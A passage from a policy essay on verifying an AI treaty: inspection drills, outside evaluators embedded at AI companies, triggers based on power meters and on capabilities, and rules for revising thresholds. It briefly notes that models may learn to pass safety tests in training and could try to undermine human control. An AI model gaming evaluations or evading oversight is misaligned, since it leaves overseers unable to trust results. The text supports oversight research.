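Inspectors therefore need drills. The test-ban treaty's organisation held a large field exercise in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. It used the lessons to plan new equipment and training, and ran three smaller exercises in 2012 and 2013. In November and December 2014, it sent inspectors and about 150 tonnes of equipment to Jordan for five weeks to search an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres for signs of an imaginary explosion. They tried 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits.

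Britain began practice challenge inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. It reported that hosts could protect most secrets by managing inspectors' access, which supported the case for including managed access in the treaty. The OPCW has since run its own exercises.

These exercises improved procedures, but each host had agreed to the exercise and wanted it to go well. They are weak evidence of how a state with something to hide would behave, and no member has requested a real challenge inspection despite years of OPCW practice. A drill at B's data centre should at least include surprise. The secretariat could choose the site by lot, give only the notice in the clause, and have a small team at the site hide an undeclared job from both the inspectors and their hosts.

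Drills can also expose a shortage of skilled staff. If the inspectors cannot find the staged job, the secretariat may need better inspectors more than better sensors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced AI.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

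Two companies now let outsiders work in their offices. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the company can remove or restrict |
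|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with company equipment and internal tools | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Certain sensitive information |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, test results and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Confidential information, and employees' statements that neither OpenAI confirms nor Apollo can establish independently |
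| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | A report under its own editorial control | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

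The Anthropic terms come partly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of OpenAI's terms and argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a critic's complaint that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects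 to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Neither company has published a term under which a particular finding would oblige it to release data, widen access or stop a run. This matters because evaluators and companies can disagree about whether a threshold has been reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could therefore make its disagreement public but had no power to make Anthropic respond.

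Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have more power. American law sets a trigger with an obligation attached: if a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally place it in receivership or conservatorship within 90 days. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its promise, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, to disclose cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. It published six reports with the framework, but the scheme is voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

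These arrangements are still useful models for silent running. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the secretariat should do the same for each state. METR had already compared several rivals at once in a month-long assessment. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

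A company could go further now by letting an evaluator run a power trigger at one of its data centres. Weekly tests at a single site would provide only 26 tests per sensor in six months, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the company would learn how long it takes to produce the records and what they reveal. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that a government centre and industry build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. A data centre built for testing could host hundreds of staged breaches without exposing any customer's work. IFP also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

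Capability triggers need a longer trial period without obligations than triggers based on power meters do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that the model learned to pass them in training. For such triggers, the parties could publish the measurements for a year or two before deciding which result should oblige anyone to act.

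### Changing a threshold without reopening the agreement

A threshold that passes its trial can soon be out of date. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, the 2025 draft's limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to prevent the same capability. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical treaty's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months.

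Drafters usually put changeable details in a technical annex, which states can amend more easily than the main text. This can still be slow. In the chemical treaty, a technical change recommended by the council takes effect without a conference if no member objects within 90 days. Several states proposed adding Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's list in October 2018, after the Salisbury attack in England, and the change took effect in June 2020. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a stronger rule. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the reduction of a listed chemical, and the change normally binds every member six months later, including those that voted against it. Members have tightened the limits several times without using the vote, always by consensus.

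The clause should make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. If loosening were easy, B and its allies could raise the power margin from 4 megawatts to 8 just before B started a secret run, and the run would not set off the trigger. If tightening were hard, B could wait for better algorithms and block any attempt to lower the compute limit. To keep up with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, the secretariat would have to cut that limit by about 42% every six months, so the power to make only small adjustments would not be enough.

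A could also abuse tightening by pressing for too narrow a margin. The secretariat can check for this by applying the proposed threshold to last year's stored readings and counting the alarms it would have caused. If there are too many, the parties need better instruments before they can tighten the margin. The secretariat should run a new instrument beside the old one for at least a month before the new readings carry any consequences.

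A review date forces the parties to look at the thresholds even if nobody has complained. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference every five years. Thirty 60-day training runs could take place one after another in that time, so an AI agreement would need a review about every six months. But a review conference can end without agreement, which leaves the old thresholds in place.

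The parties could also make a provision expire unless they renew it. A cautious government may find it easier to accept automatic halts for three years than for ever. But an expiry date favours whoever wants the provision to end, as Russia demonstrated in 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea. New START allowed only one extension, and its inspection rights ended with the treaty in February 2026. Expiry is safer for a temporary change to a number, provided that the previous number then returns. The revision clause might read:

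> The technical secretariat shall review the thresholds and instruments in the annex every six months. It may tighten a threshold by up to half if the previous year's readings show that false alarms would stay within the agreed limit. The change takes effect after 30 days unless three quarters of all council members vote to block it. Loosening a threshold requires the votes of three quarters of all members and takes effect after 90 days. When a temporary threshold expires, the previous one applies. No change affects an alarm that has already occurred.

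The 90-day delay would outlast a 60-day run, so B could not loosen the threshold to cover a run it had already begun. An honest state might face needless requests for data during those months, for example if a new kind of chip draws power less steadily. The annex should contain only measurements, instruments and lists of permitted equipment. If it also contained the obligations, the secretariat could replace a request for records with a halt through what looked like a technical update, and few governments would sign an agreement that allowed that.
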